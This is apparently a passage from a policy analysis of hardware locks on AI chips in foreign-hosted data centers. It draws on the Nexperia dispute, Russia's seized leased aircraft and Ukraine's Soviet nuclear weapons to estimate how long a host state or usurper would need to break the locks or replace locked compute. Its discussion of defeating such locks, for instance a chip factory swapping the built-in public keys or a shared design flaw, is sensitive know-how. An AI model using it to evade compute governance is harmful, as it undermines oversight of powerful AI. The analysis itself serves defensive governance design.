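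Emirati officials have responded by redesigning the 5 GW campus. They will probably divide most of it among several sites, and are considering underground halls, mountain locations for the most sensitive data, and air defenses. If 1 GW were split equally among five sites, a strike that destroyed one would remove 20% of the capacity. But each new site needs its own grid connection, cooling and backup power, and large training runs work best when the chips are close together.

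Dispersal would give foreign keyholders little protection from the host, which controls all five sites. It might make a takeover easier, because inspectors would have more places to visit and the Emirati military would have a permanent reason to be at the sites. At a conference in Abu Dhabi in November 2026, the UAE government's head of cybersecurity said that data centers have to be secured "as sovereign assets", and that this protection must extend to every supplier with remote access to their systems (Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026)). That is sensible advice for a country under attack, but it could also give the host more say over the remote connections that an American operator would use to try to stop the machines.

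## What host states gain by expropriation: Nexperia and Russia's leased aircraft

No state has yet expropriated a large AI cluster. In 2025, Dutch authorities took control of the head office of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, and the company then lost control of its factories in China. Russia has kept several hundred foreign-owned aircraft since 2022. The two cases show how long technology stays useful after outsiders stop supporting it. They are weaker evidence about locked compute, because chip factories and aircraft can run without a foreign keyholder's signature.

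### The Dutch take control of Nexperia's head office

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes simple chips that switch and regulate current in cars and household appliances. Bruegel, a research institute in Brussels, estimates that Nexperia meets 40% of the European car industry's need for such chips. The Chinese company Wingtech bought Nexperia between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

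On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act against Nexperia, using a 1952 law that no minister had used before. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) accuses Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, of improperly transferring money, technology and production assets to a foreign entity. The order let the minister block or reverse company decisions, but ordinary production could continue. It also barred changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, business and staff for a year, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

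Some of Nexperia's board members had meanwhile gone to the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles company disputes. In October the court suspended Zhang and appointed a temporary director with the deciding vote. It also transferred all but one of Nexperia's shares to an administrator. Wingtech still owned the company but no longer had the votes to control it. On paper, the new management in Nijmegen controlled every Nexperia subsidiary worldwide.

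### The Chinese factories stop taking orders

In early October China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. Nexperia makes most of its wafers, the silicon discs that each carry many chips, in Europe. It had sent most of them to a plant in Dongguan for cutting and packaging, so the block cut European carmakers off from chips whose wafers were made in Europe.

Carmakers elsewhere also ran short of chips. Honda shut a plant in Mexico on October 28 and halved output at its factory in Canada, according to TTNews. About 110,000 vehicles were affected, according to a memo to Honda's dealers reported in CDG News' *Honda trims profit outlook as tariffs and Nexperia fallout disrupt production* (2025). Honda then cut its annual operating profit forecast from 700 billion yen to 550 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Honda Cuts Outlook on Global Chip Shortage, Gloomy EV Demand* (2025), although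 weak demand in Asia was also hurting its sales.

Meanwhile, managers in China stopped following instructions from Nijmegen. Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025) accuses them of refusing to pay for wafers, opening their own bank accounts and telling customers to pay into them, and misappropriating the Chinese companies' corporate seals. In China a company's seal makes its documents binding, so whoever holds it can act for the company, much as someone with a private key can sign for its owner.

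Nexperia's head office stopped supplying wafers to its plant in Dongguan, China, on October 26. It said it was still selling wafers directly to customers and that the plant should have had enough stock for several months.

On November 1 the United States and China announced a deal under which exports would resume. Karremans suspended his order on November 19, after 50 days, and called this a constructive step in response to Chinese goodwill. Orrick's *China’s Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action* (2026) points out that he did not revoke the order. The company remained divided after the suspension, with the court's measures still in force and the Chinese managers still refusing to obey the head office.

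### Each court reaches only what is nearby

On February 11, 2026, the Enterprise Chamber ordered an investigation into Nexperia's management and kept Zhang suspended. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* explains that the share transfer was not an expropriation, because it was temporary and Wingtech's holding company remained the owner.

Wingtech sued in Dongguan in May, seeking 8 billion yuan and the return of control. In August the Dongguan court froze Nexperia's shares in its Chinese subsidiaries until August 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026). Until then, a deal to divide the company could not transfer those shares without the court's agreement.

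The Enterprise Chamber responded on November 11 by ordering Wingtech to drop two of its claims in Dongguan and to stop obstructing Nexperia's business. According to a Wingtech filing described in Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), most violations carry a fine of €5 million each or per day, up to €300 million in total. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China. The maximum fine is about 4% of the $8 billion Wingtech claims to have lost, so it may not make the company comply.

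By late 2026 each side had kept roughly what it physically held. Nexperia could not get financial data from its Chinese subsidiaries, and it removed them from its accounts. Losing control of them led to $1.18bn in one-off losses in its 2025 results (Evertiq, *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units*, 2026). Wingtech fared worse, with revenue falling by 93% in the first nine months of 2026. Its auditor could not verify 57% of its assets, most of which were in parts of Nexperia that Wingtech could not access.

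Both halves kept working, however. In *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (Ma, 2026), an article from the state-run China Daily, the Chinese unit says it began small-batch production on a new type of wafer in March 2026, reached mass production less than 11 months after the cutoff, and delivered more than 40 billion chips in that time. No independent source appears to have checked these figures.

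The Dutch side expanded its plants in Malaysia and the Philippines and signed up outside manufacturers. Its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $389 million, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia grows revenue for another quarter without its Chinese units* (2026). At that rate, its annual revenue would be about $1.56 billion, roughly a quarter less than the whole group's in 2024.

A government that seized a cloud company's head office might likewise fail to gain control of its data centers abroad if local managers refused to cooperate and the host government backed them. It would have a better chance than Nexperia's new management had, because a cloud company's engineers can operate machines remotely, whereas Nexperia could not run its Dongguan packaging line from Nijmegen. To keep control of the machines, the local managers would have to cut the connection to headquarters before headquarters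 shut them down.

The corporate seals suggest a danger for keyholders too. If a foreign foundation left its signing device with a subsidiary in the host state, the host could get the device by winning over the local staff. The staff could then sign even if the foundation's head office forbade it. The head office could still ask the other keyholders to revoke the key, if the scheme's rules allowed them to do so quickly.

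### Russia keeps the leased aircraft

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its airlines were leasing about 500 aircraft, worth roughly $10 billion, from foreign companies, many of them based in Ireland. A leasing company owns the aircraft and can normally take it back if the airline breaks the contract. EU sanctions required European lessors to end their Russian leases by March 28, and the lessors asked for their aircraft back.

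Russia moved faster, banning the export of aircraft through a government resolution that took effect on March 10. On March 14, President Vladimir Putin signed a law that let airlines add foreign-owned aircraft to the Russian register. AerCap, the largest lessor, got only 22 of its 135 aircraft out of the country. Roughly 400 foreign-owned aircraft remained in Russia.

Many of the aircraft were registered in Bermuda, and on March 12 Bermuda's regulator suspended their certificates of airworthiness, without which an airliner may not lawfully fly. Russia issued its own certificates, and the aircraft kept flying because the suspension had no physical effect on them.

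Losing the certificates and the leases mattered more outside Russia, where authorities could detain the aircraft. Russia's transport minister said in March 2022 that the country had lost 78 aircraft this way. Airlines then kept most of the others on domestic routes or flew them to countries unlikely to detain them.

Airliners also need navigation database updates every 28 days, which resemble a periodic license. But an expired database only produces a warning, and pilots can still navigate by other means. If a chip's license worked that way, a state that seized the chip could ignore the warning.

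### How the fleet flew without Airbus and Boeing

Airbus and Boeing stopped supplying parts and technical support to Russian airlines in early March 2022. Reuters reported that by August, airlines were stripping some jets for parts, including a nearly new Airbus A350, to keep others in service. Reuters later found that at least $1.2 billion of aircraft parts had reached Russian airlines between May 2022 and June 2023, often through middlemen in countries that had not imposed sanctions. Aeroflot, Russia's largest airline, sent an Airbus A330 to Iran for repairs.

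These methods worked well enough to restore passenger numbers. Russian airlines carried about 111 million people in 2021, 95 million in 2022 and almost 112 million in 2024.

The aircraft seem to have become less reliable, although the data are poor. Novaya Gazeta Europe, a newspaper run by exiled Russian journalists, counted 208 aviation incidents in 2024, up from 161 in 2023. The count depends on which incidents become public, and it includes Russian-built aircraft that never relied on Airbus or Boeing. In September 2023 an Airbus A320 landed in a field after a hydraulic failure, and everyone on board survived. No large Western-built passenger jet flown by a Russian airline had a fatal crash in the first three years after the sanctions, but fatal crashes are rare even in a deteriorating fleet, so this is weak evidence about how worn the aircraft were.

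Some newer aircraft were the hardest to keep in service. The newspaper Kommersant reported in October 2024 that Russian airlines had parked 34 of their 66 Airbus A320neo and A321neo jets, mainly because of problems with their Pratt & Whitney engines. Defects in these engines also grounded aircraft elsewhere, but airlines outside Russia could send the engines to approved workshops. Older models were easier to maintain because more traders could supply parts for them and more mechanics could repair them.

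Withdrawing support therefore degraded the fleet without disabling it. Russia had advantages that another host state might lack, including a long history of building aircraft, experienced mechanics and hundreds of similar jets to strip for parts.

### Who paid for the aircraft

The owners turned to their insurers, who disputed which of them was liable. In June 2025 the High Court in London ruled that the owners had lost their aircraft on March 10, 2022, because of the Russian export ban. The loss therefore fell under cover for war and government seizure rather than ordinary accidents. AerCap won just over $1 billion.

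In September 2023 a Russian state-owned insurer paid AerCap $645 million for 17 of the aircraft and five spare engines, all leased to Aeroflot and its subsidiary Rossiya. The government financed deals of this kind from its National Wealth Fund, which holds oil revenue. These settlements benefited Russia because its airlines could then fly the aircraft abroad with less fear of losing them.

The result was close to a forced sale. Russia took the aircraft when it needed them, used them for more than a year, and then bought those for which clear title was worth the price. Western insurers bore much of the remaining cost. Data center owners can also buy political risk insurance, so insurers might bear much of the cost if a state seized a data center, but a payout would not switch off the chips.

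### What expropriation law can and cannot do

International law allows a state to expropriate foreign property. Investment treaties, which protect companies from one country when they invest in another, typically require an expropriating state to act for a public purpose, follow fair procedures, avoid discrimination and pay compensation. Compensation is usually the property's market value just before the taking, or before news of it lowered the price.

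A state can also expropriate indirectly, by leaving the owner with the title but taking nearly all the control or value of the property. Claims of indirect expropriation are harder to win, because governments are allowed to regulate companies in good faith without paying for every loss, and some treaties exempt measures that protect essential security.

Wolters Kluwer's *A Crash Foretold* says that Wingtech has reportedly begun arbitration under the investment treaty between China and the Netherlands. Techzine's *Wingtech demands billions from the Dutch due to Nexperia interference* reports that legal experts doubt it will win full compensation. The Dutch government can argue that it suspended its order after 50 days and never took the shares. Wingtech can reply that, regardless of who formally owns the shares, it has had no control of the company for more than a year.

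Such a case usually takes about three to five years from filing to a decision, and collecting the money can take much longer. The former owners of Yukos, a Russian oil company, began arbitration against Russia in 2005 and won $50 billion in 2014. The Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's last challenge in October 2025, and Russia had still not paid.

In principle, a state that breaks international law should first restore what it took, but arbitrators nearly always award money instead. They cannot physically recover a factory, and by the time they decide, the property may have changed beyond recognition or have a new owner. The convention that governs many investment cases requires member states to enforce the financial part of an award as if it were a judgment of their own courts, but does not require them to enforce an order to return property. A winner can therefore try to seize the losing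 state's commercial assets in another country, although immunity protects embassies and most other government property.

Expropriation law protects the owner of a cluster better than its keyholders. A keyholder that had put no money into the data center might have no investment to sue over, even though the seizure had destroyed its veto. A foreign government with a key would have to rely on whatever treaty created the scheme. A usurper could also comply with the law by having a plausible public purpose, following fair procedures and paying the full market price. The compensation rules might then treat the seizure as an ordinary purchase, even if the usurper's aim was to stay in power forever.

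### Applying both cases to an AI cluster

What matters most in each case is whether the host could find a substitute for whatever outsiders withdrew.

| What outsiders withdraw | Can the host find a substitute? | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bermuda's airworthiness certificates | Yes, its own certificates | Aircraft fly at home but risk detention abroad |
| Aircraft parts | Partly, through middlemen and stripped jets | The fleet keeps flying and probably becomes less reliable |
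| Overhauls of the newest engines | Often not | Airlines park about half of the affected jets |
| European wafers for Dongguan | Yes, within 5 to 11 months by the plant's account | Production continues after a disruption |
| Spare parts for an AI cluster | Partly, from other servers in the cluster | Capacity shrinks slowly |
| Renewals of a periodic license | Only by obtaining enough signatures or defeating the lock | All the locked chips stop when the license expires |

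A buyer cut off from wafers or aircraft parts can look for another supplier, but only the keyholders can produce a valid signature. This is the main reason to expect a periodic license to restrain a host much more than an embargo does. These cases don't show how hard the lock would be to break, since Russia and the Dongguan plant never had to break one.

In other respects, a seized cluster would be easier to run than a seized aircraft. A worn aircraft part can kill people, whereas a failed AI chip usually means some lost work. A cluster also contains thousands of identical chips, so engineers can repair some servers with parts from others. But large training runs still need skilled staff. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, most of them caused by hardware, yet Meta's engineers kept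 it going more than 90% of the time. A host's engineers would probably lose more time at first, particularly if the operator had kept them away from its software.

AI hardware loses value much faster than an aircraft, which can fly for 25 years or more. Suppose a cluster is worth $10 billion when the host takes it, its market value halves every two years, and arbitration lasts four years. By the time the arbitrators decide, the cluster is worth $2.5 billion. If the value of its work falls at the same rate, the host has already had three quarters of the value the machines will ever produce, so an order to return them would come too late to prevent most of the gain. At 5% simple interest, the owner is owed $12 billion, which is fair compensation if the host pays.

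AI chips also become outdated quickly, which limits what a host can gain by seizing them. Russia could plan on using its newest leased jets for decades, but a state that seized AI chips would fall behind within a few years unless it could buy or make newer ones. That would deter a government that wanted a lasting AI industry, but it would matter much less to a usurper who needed a few months of computing to secure his position.

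A host planning a seizure would gain most by waiting until new chips arrived. Designers could reduce that advantage by giving the newest hardware the shortest licenses and lengthening them as the hardware aged. Operators would probably resist, because the risk of an interruption would then be greatest while their machines were most valuable.

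## Ukraine's nuclear weapons, 1991 to 1994: holding locked hardware without the codes

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Ukraine inherited the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal, but not the authority to launch it or the launch codes, which stayed in Moscow. This is the closest historical parallel to a host state that holds a locked cluster without enough keyholders' signatures to run it. Ukraine gave the weapons up, and there is no public evidence that it ever unlocked one, so there are only estimates of how long the locks would have held.

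### What Ukraine held and what Moscow kept

Budjeryn (2022), in *Non-Proliferation and State Succession*, reconstructs the case from archives and interviews. Ukraine had 176 intercontinental missiles with 1,240 warheads, 44 long-range bombers with about 600 nuclear cruise missiles, and about 2,600 tactical weapons, meant for shorter-range battlefield use.

*Denuclearization Again?* (Budjeryn and Sinovets, 2018) reports that on December 25, 1991, the last Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, gave Russian president Boris Yeltsin the briefcase for authorizing a nuclear strike. Yeltsin shared launch authority with the commander of the former Soviet republics' joint forces. Underground cables connected the missile units directly to Moscow.

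In April 1992 Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, ordered his defense ministry to take "administrative" control of the strategic forces (long-range missiles and bombers). The ministry set up a center to oversee everything these units did except command and control, which included launches. The troops gradually shifted their loyalty to Ukraine. The guards at the central warhead stores had sworn allegiance to it by mid-1993, although the top missile commanders kept their Soviet oath until early 1994.

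Kravchuk also wanted a "blocking button" that would let him stop a launch ordered by Moscow. The head of a Ukrainian company that designed missile guidance systems told him that nobody could add one to the command system without Russia's consent.

Experts still disagree about what Kravchuk had instead. *The Disintegration of the USSR* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025) discusses Budjeryn's later book, which describes a veto that depended entirely on one general's willingness to consult Kravchuk before obeying Moscow. Steven Pifer, an American diplomat in the negotiations, remembers Ukrainian officials saying that no missile would launch without Kravchuk's own order. A foreign keyholder should be wary of a veto like the one Budjeryn describes, because if the chips do not check for the keyholder's signature, the veto depends on whether the engineer who receives the order respects it.

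### Estimates of the time needed for independent control

The shortest estimate came from senior Russian officers, who thought Ukraine would need six months to a year to decipher the codes, according to Time magazine. They said Ukraine was making an all-out effort, especially on its cruise missiles and bombs. Russia wanted Western help in removing the weapons, so its officers had a reason to make the danger sound urgent.

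Unnamed Western analysts cited in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s nukeless fate* (2023) estimated that Ukraine would have needed 12 to 18 months to break the codes and gain full operational control. Harvard's Belfer Center says only that Ukraine could have developed the missing parts of a weapons program "in a relatively short time". In Arms Control Today's *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances* (2022), Budjeryn likewise says only that Ukraine could technically have established control "with some effort".

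Some Ukrainians with military experience were more pessimistic. General Volodymyr Tolubko, one of the few who openly wanted to keep a nuclear deterrent, wrote in July 1993 that Ukraine had neither the time nor the money to develop a nuclear program on its own. He proposed operating the weapons jointly with Russia. Volodymyr Horbulin, later the president's national security adviser, also thought time and resources were the main obstacles.

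These estimates differ partly because they describe different tasks. Deciphering a code takes less work than building a command system, and maintaining an arsenal for decades takes more work than either. The figures of 6 to 18 months cover at most the first two tasks, and nobody tested those figures.

Even if Ukraine had broken the codes, the intercontinental missiles would have been poorly suited to deterring a neighbor because they had ranges of 10,000 kilometers or more. Budjeryn asks whether Ukraine could credibly have threatened Vladivostok, on Russia's Pacific coast.

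### Why Ukraine gave the weapons up

Ukraine's parliament declared its wish to be free of nuclear weapons in July 1990, more than a year before independence. One reason was the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, which had turned many Ukrainians against nuclear technology. Another was that keeping weapons only Moscow could command would have kept Ukraine inside Moscow's military system. The diplomat Volodymyr Vasylenko argued that Ukraine could not be fully independent as a nuclear power, according to the Arms Control Association's *Ukraine’s Nuclear Predicament and the Nonproliferation Regime*.

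Maintenance was a serious problem. Ukraine built missiles, but of the former Soviet republics only Russia could design and produce warheads. Kravchuk doubted that Ukraine could keep the weapons safe without Russian help. Time reported that Ukraine had stopped letting Russian engineers do routine maintenance on the missiles, and that the Russians feared the missiles were deteriorating. Ukraine's missile factory serviced other missiles in Russia, and its chief designer suggested trading that work for Russian maintenance of the warheads.

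Financial need and the risk of diplomatic isolation also pushed Ukraine toward disarmament. It had hyperinflation and needed large loans from the International Monetary Fund, where the United States had great influence. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognized only five nuclear states, and Washington had made diplomatic recognition of the new countries conditional on a promise to disarm. In February 1993, Ukraine's foreign ministry warned that keeping the weapons would make the country a violator of international rules. But in a 1993 poll cited by Euromaidan Press, 45% preferred nuclear status and 35% disarmament.

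In January 1994 the presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States signed a deal under which Ukraine would send its warheads to Russia in exchange for fuel for its nuclear power plants. The United States would help pay for dismantling the missiles and bombers. That December, in Budapest, the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. Ukrainian negotiators had wanted stronger guarantees and knew they had not got them. The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996.

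Russia broke its promise when it seized Crimea in 2014, and again when it launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Budjeryn still thinks disarmament was the right choice. But a government asked to accept foreign locks on its data centers in exchange for security promises could reasonably cite Ukraine's experience as a reason to doubt those promises.

### How much of this the locks explain

If the estimates of 6 to 18 months to break the locks are roughly right, the locks alone cannot explain why Ukraine gave up the weapons. Ukraine held the strategic weapons for about two years before it signed the January 1994 deal, and the last warheads stayed for more than two years after that, so a government determined to break the locks would probably have had time.

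Belarus and Kazakhstan also inherited Soviet strategic missiles under Moscow's control, but they agreed to disarm much sooner than Ukraine. Belarus wanted to be free of nuclear weapons and needed no pressure. Kazakhstan claimed for a few months in 1992 to be a temporary nuclear state, then agreed to disarm before a visit to Washington, where its president also hoped to sign an oil deal. Politics explains the differences in timing better than the locks do.

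The tactical weapons left Ukraine first, although they may have been the least securely locked. Polina Sinovets, in the same forum as Pifer, thinks they probably had no code locks. Kravchuk suspended their removal in February 1992, but it resumed in April and finished by the June deadline. RFE/RL reports that civilian officials in one region called the removal a mistake, but some of the military hierarchy still answered to Moscow. Officers' loyalty to Moscow therefore helped prevent Ukraine from keeping weapons that may have had no locks.

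Doubts about those locks help explain why Russia was in a hurry. Russian officials threatened that weapons left in Ukraine might be destroyed in place. Moscow could be more patient about the strategic weapons, partly because it controlled their launch. The locks probably gave the governments time to negotiate, and they weakened any Ukrainian threat to use the missiles.

It is unclear how hard Ukraine tried to break the locks. In December 1992 its foreign ministry told Western embassies that it had not sought control of the explosive devices because it did not intend to possess nuclear weapons. This contradicts the Russian officers' account, and both sides had reasons to slant their accounts. Budjeryn found that few Ukrainian politicians wanted a permanent nuclear deterrent.

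A usurper with a locked cluster might care little about loans, treaties or his country's reputation, all of which put pressure on Ukraine. Keyholders would then have only the lock to rely on, and some informed people expected the lock on Ukraine's weapons to last between 6 and 18 months.

### A state that cheats secretly and one that defies openly

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* distinguishes two ways a state might attack the locks on its AI chips. A state that pretends to keep its commitments might assign hundreds of specialists to the work, but inspections and foreign intelligence limit what it can do unnoticed. A state that openly breaks its commitments could assign thousands of experts to hardware in its possession and would not have to hide the damage.

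Ukraine was somewhere in between. It had skilled missile engineers and growing physical control of the weapons, but its official policy was not to try to unlock them. A usurper whose soldiers have occupied a data center is the second kind of adversary.

The number of chips protects against some attacks much better than others. A state might need to defeat only one device to steal secret data, such as a model's weights, but it might have to alter thousands or even millions to run a cluster without licenses. According to the technical report, a flaw in the lock's logic could give the state a method that works on all its chips. The state would have to repeat physical alterations on each chip, so its pace would depend on its equipment, its success rate, and the time and cost per chip.

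A simple formula shows why this matters:

T = R + (N × h) / (s × k)

T is the total time, and R is the time needed to find a method that works. N is the number of working chips the state wants, h the hours per attempt, s the share of attempts that succeed, and k the number of teams working at once. Suppose 200 teams work around the clock, each attempt takes 10 hours, and half of the attempts ruin the chip. Once the method was found, unlocking 10,000 chips would take 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Unlocking 50,000 would take about seven months and ruin another 50,000. If the flaw were in the logic and engineers could exploit it on every chip at once, T would be close to R.

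These numbers are invented, but they show that a large cluster's size protects it less if the usurper needs only part of it. The estimates for Ukraine do not separate R from the work on each weapon, so we cannot simply scale them up to a cluster.

### When evidence of tampering helps

Ansari argues that governance hardware should be tamper-evident, meaning that it reliably shows interference, rather than tamper-proof. His model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check whether states are diverting nuclear material. The agency cannot physically prevent diversion, but the risk of discovery discourages it.

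This is a sensible standard for a state that wants to look compliant. It might have helped in 1993, when Russian officers claimed that Ukraine was trying to break the codes and Ukraine denied any such intention. Inspectors could have calmed the dispute if they had found the seals on the weapons intact, and other governments would have had an early warning if the seals had been broken.

Evidence of tampering is much less useful once a state acts openly. If soldiers have publicly seized a data center, the keyholders learn nothing new from a broken seal. They need the chips to stay locked long enough for somebody to act. Even before a seizure, a host could study similar chips elsewhere without breaking the cluster's seals.

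*Technical Options* draws a related distinction between tamper evidence, which is enough for checking what a state has done with its chips, and *tamper response*, which permanently disables a chip before an attacker can get around the lock. A guarantee about future use also needs tamper response. A state that attacked chips with this protection would risk destroying the machines it wanted to use. However, *Technical Options* recommends developing tamper evidence first, within one to three years, and leaves protection against an openly hostile state as a possible separate project. It suggests governments with classified knowledge of hardware security may be better placed to judge whether such protection is feasible.

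Under the report's general test, most actors should lose more by breaking the rules than they would gain. A lock that passes this test for companies and ordinary governments might still fail against a usurper, because control of a whole country could be worth almost any number of ruined chips to him.

### How AI chips differ from nuclear warheads

Nuclear warheads need specialized maintenance, and Ukraine's dependence on Russia to provide it added to the pressure to disarm. Seized chips would wear out too slowly to put similar pressure on a host. An unlocked chip is also easier to use than a missile aimed at another continent, because the chip can run many kinds of AI system.

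Time helps the keyholders more with chips than it did with warheads. *Technical Options* cites an estimate that a generation of chips stops being useful for the most advanced AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears. If a state seized a cluster when the next generation came out and needed 18 months to unlock it, it would lose roughly 40% to 55% of the chips' remaining useful life for that work. But it could spend those months building new, unlocked compute.

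A shared flaw is probably a greater danger in a cluster of identical chips than it was in Ukraine's arsenal, which contained several kinds of missile and bomb. Keyholders could not rely on fixing a flaw in the chips after a seizure, because the host could refuse to install the update.

Designers could put one lock on half of the chips and an independently designed lock on the other half. If a host has a 30% chance of finding a flaw in any one design, a single design gives it a 30% chance of unlocking everything. With two designs, the chance of unlocking everything falls to 9%, but the chance of unlocking at least half rises to 51%. Using two designs would help only if half the cluster were too little for the host's purposes. Putting both locks on every chip would force the host to defeat both to use any of them, but the chips would be more expensive and would have more ways to fail for honest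 operators.

Budjeryn argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty greatly strengthened the case against Ukraine's claim to the weapons on its territory, because nearly every country had accepted rules about who could have nuclear weapons. No comparable treaty governs who may run a large AI cluster. Until one exists, a host that breaks the locks on a cluster can more easily claim that it is only using its own property.

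## How long a state needs to replace locked AI compute

A host state that cannot break the locks on a cluster can try to assemble equivalent computing power elsewhere. That could take years if it has to clear land and order every chip, but it might take only weeks if companies on its territory already own enough unlocked chips.

### The slowest part decides

A working cluster needs a site, electricity, chips, a network to connect them and people to run it. A state can work on all five at once, so the slowest one determines its replacement time:

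replacement time = max(site, power, chips, network, staff)

Suppose a state needs four months for the building, eight for the power, six for the chips, five for the network and two for the staff. If it works on all five at once, it needs eight months. Allies who delayed the chips by a month would gain nothing, because the state would still be waiting for electricity.

The parts overlap in practice, since engineers cannot install chips that have not arrived. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how this research organization tracks data centers, assumes that chips go into use three months after they are sold. Adding this lag makes the chips the slowest part, at nine months.

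### How fast companies have built

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

| Site | What the builders started with | Time | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's Colossus, Memphis | An empty factory | 122 days | About 100,000 H100e |
| xAI's Colossus 2, Memphis | A large warehouse | 12 months to reach 1 GW, as projected | 1,475,000 H100e by late November 2026 |
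| Huawei's Horinger site, Inner Mongolia | Uncleared land | 20 months to the first working building, 34 months to the third | 19,000 H100e, then 81,000 |

The four-month record is a poor guide to how long building from nothing would take. BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an investment firm's report, notes that xAI put Colossus in a former Electrolux factory, and quotes the company as saying it had been told to expect 24 months. xAI also brought in mobile gas turbines because the local grid could not supply enough power at first. The 122 days do not include the time the chipmaker TSMC needed to make the chips.

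Gigawatt sites take longer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reports that the sites it tracked need between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW. These figures rely partly on projections, and the shortest, 12 months for Colossus 2, is xAI's own plan.

Data centers can take longer to build than planned. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio to pass 1 GW the following May. A year later it put the site's computing equipment at 676 MW. Cooling and other overhead typically adds 20% to 50%, for a total of roughly 0.8 to 1.0 GW, so the site had probably missed the date, unless Epoch AI had changed how it made its estimates.

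In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) uses the same two records, four months and 12 months, to decide how much notice a country should give before leaving an AI agreement. He imagines a rival outside the agreement that has just acquired enough chips and is starting to build. He recommends four months' notice so that the members can stay ahead. His four-month figure therefore applies to a state that already has its chips, and one that still has to find them could need much longer.

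The Huawei site is a better example of what a country can do with its own chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the start of land clearing to October 2023. Buildings there have taken about two years on average from the start of shell construction to full operation. Huawei now has several buildings at different stages, so it can add capacity more often than every two years.

### Electricity, networks and engineers

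A cluster of 500,000 H100e as energy-efficient as Colossus 2 would need about 420 MW for its computing equipment, or 510 to 630 MW with overhead. It would cost about $16 billion, based on Epoch AI's typical figure of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. Many governments could afford that in an emergency.

*These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big* reports that a typical solar, wind or battery project in the United States takes about five years and a transmission line about a decade. But a government, unlike a company, can order a utility to disconnect other customers. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that 30 GW would be about 25% of Japan's generating capacity, 50% of France's and 90% of Britain's, so 0.6 GW would be about 0.5%, 1% and 2%. Delivering that much power to one place might be harder than finding it.

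The network matters most for training. By default, Epoch AI assumes 150 days between finishing a data center's roof and starting operation, to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. For Horinger, it assumes three months to install the servers. A state that took chips from several companies would also have to make different kinds of hardware work together, or train on the largest set of matching chips.

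Running a finished model on scattered hardware is much easier than training one that way. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A usurper who already had a model could therefore run many copies in ordinary data centers without building a large cluster.

A state that replaced the locked compute would still need skilled researchers and engineers. Barnett points out that few researchers can meaningfully advance the most capable AI, so a government would struggle to recruit the best of them in secret. A government that openly took over a company could keep its existing engineers, as Truman kept the managers of the steel mills when he seized them, although some might quit.

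### Calculating the wait for chips

The time needed to obtain enough chips depends on three numbers:

chip time = (chips wanted − unlocked stock) ÷ monthly unlocked supply

The unlocked stock includes only chips that the state can take. If the stock is at least as large as the number the state wants, the chip time is zero. A state that wants 500,000 chips, has 200,000 and can get 50,000 a month needs six months to get the other 300,000.

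All the numbers in this table are illustrative:

| Situation | Chips wanted | Unlocked stock | Monthly unlocked supply | Chip time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 500,000 | 200,000 | 50,000 | 6 months |
| The state requisitions 250,000 chips from other firms | 500,000 | 450,000 | 50,000 | 1 month |
| Foreign chip factories stop supplying it | 500,000 | 200,000 | 10,000 | 30 months |
| Nearly all chips have locks | 500,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 96 months |

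Requisition cuts the wait from six months to one because the state takes five months' supply at once. An embargo lengthens the wait. If the state in the third row had no chip factories of its own, its supply would be zero, and it would have only 200,000 chips indefinitely.

The eight-year figure in the last row applies only if the factories keep refusing to make unlocked chips. A state with an advanced factory in its territory could order it to make chips without locks. If the first unlocked chips took four months to make, and the factory then delivered 50,000 a month, the state would have the 480,000 it needs in about 14 months (4 + 480,000 ÷ 50,000).

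The factory might not even need to redesign the chip. Ansari explains that in Petrie's off-switch design, the public keys that the lock uses to check signatures are in read-only memory that the factory builds into the chip. A state that controlled the factory could presumably replace them with its own public key. The new chips would then have working locks that accepted the state's signatures.

How long a state waits depends as much on how many chips it wants as on the supply. A state that wanted to match Colossus 2, which has 1,475,000 H100e, would wait more than two years under the starting example's other assumptions. A state that wanted only to reproduce an existing level of AI could need fewer chips every year, because developers keep finding more efficient ways to train models. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60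 each year. Even a threefold fall would reduce the need from 500,000 chips to about 167,000 after a year, and the state in the starting example would already have enough.

### Why existing chips matter most at first

When locked chips first go on sale, nearly every chip in use will still be unlocked. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power, which implies a world total of about 20 million H100e. A new locked cluster of 500,000 H100e would add about 2.5% to that total.

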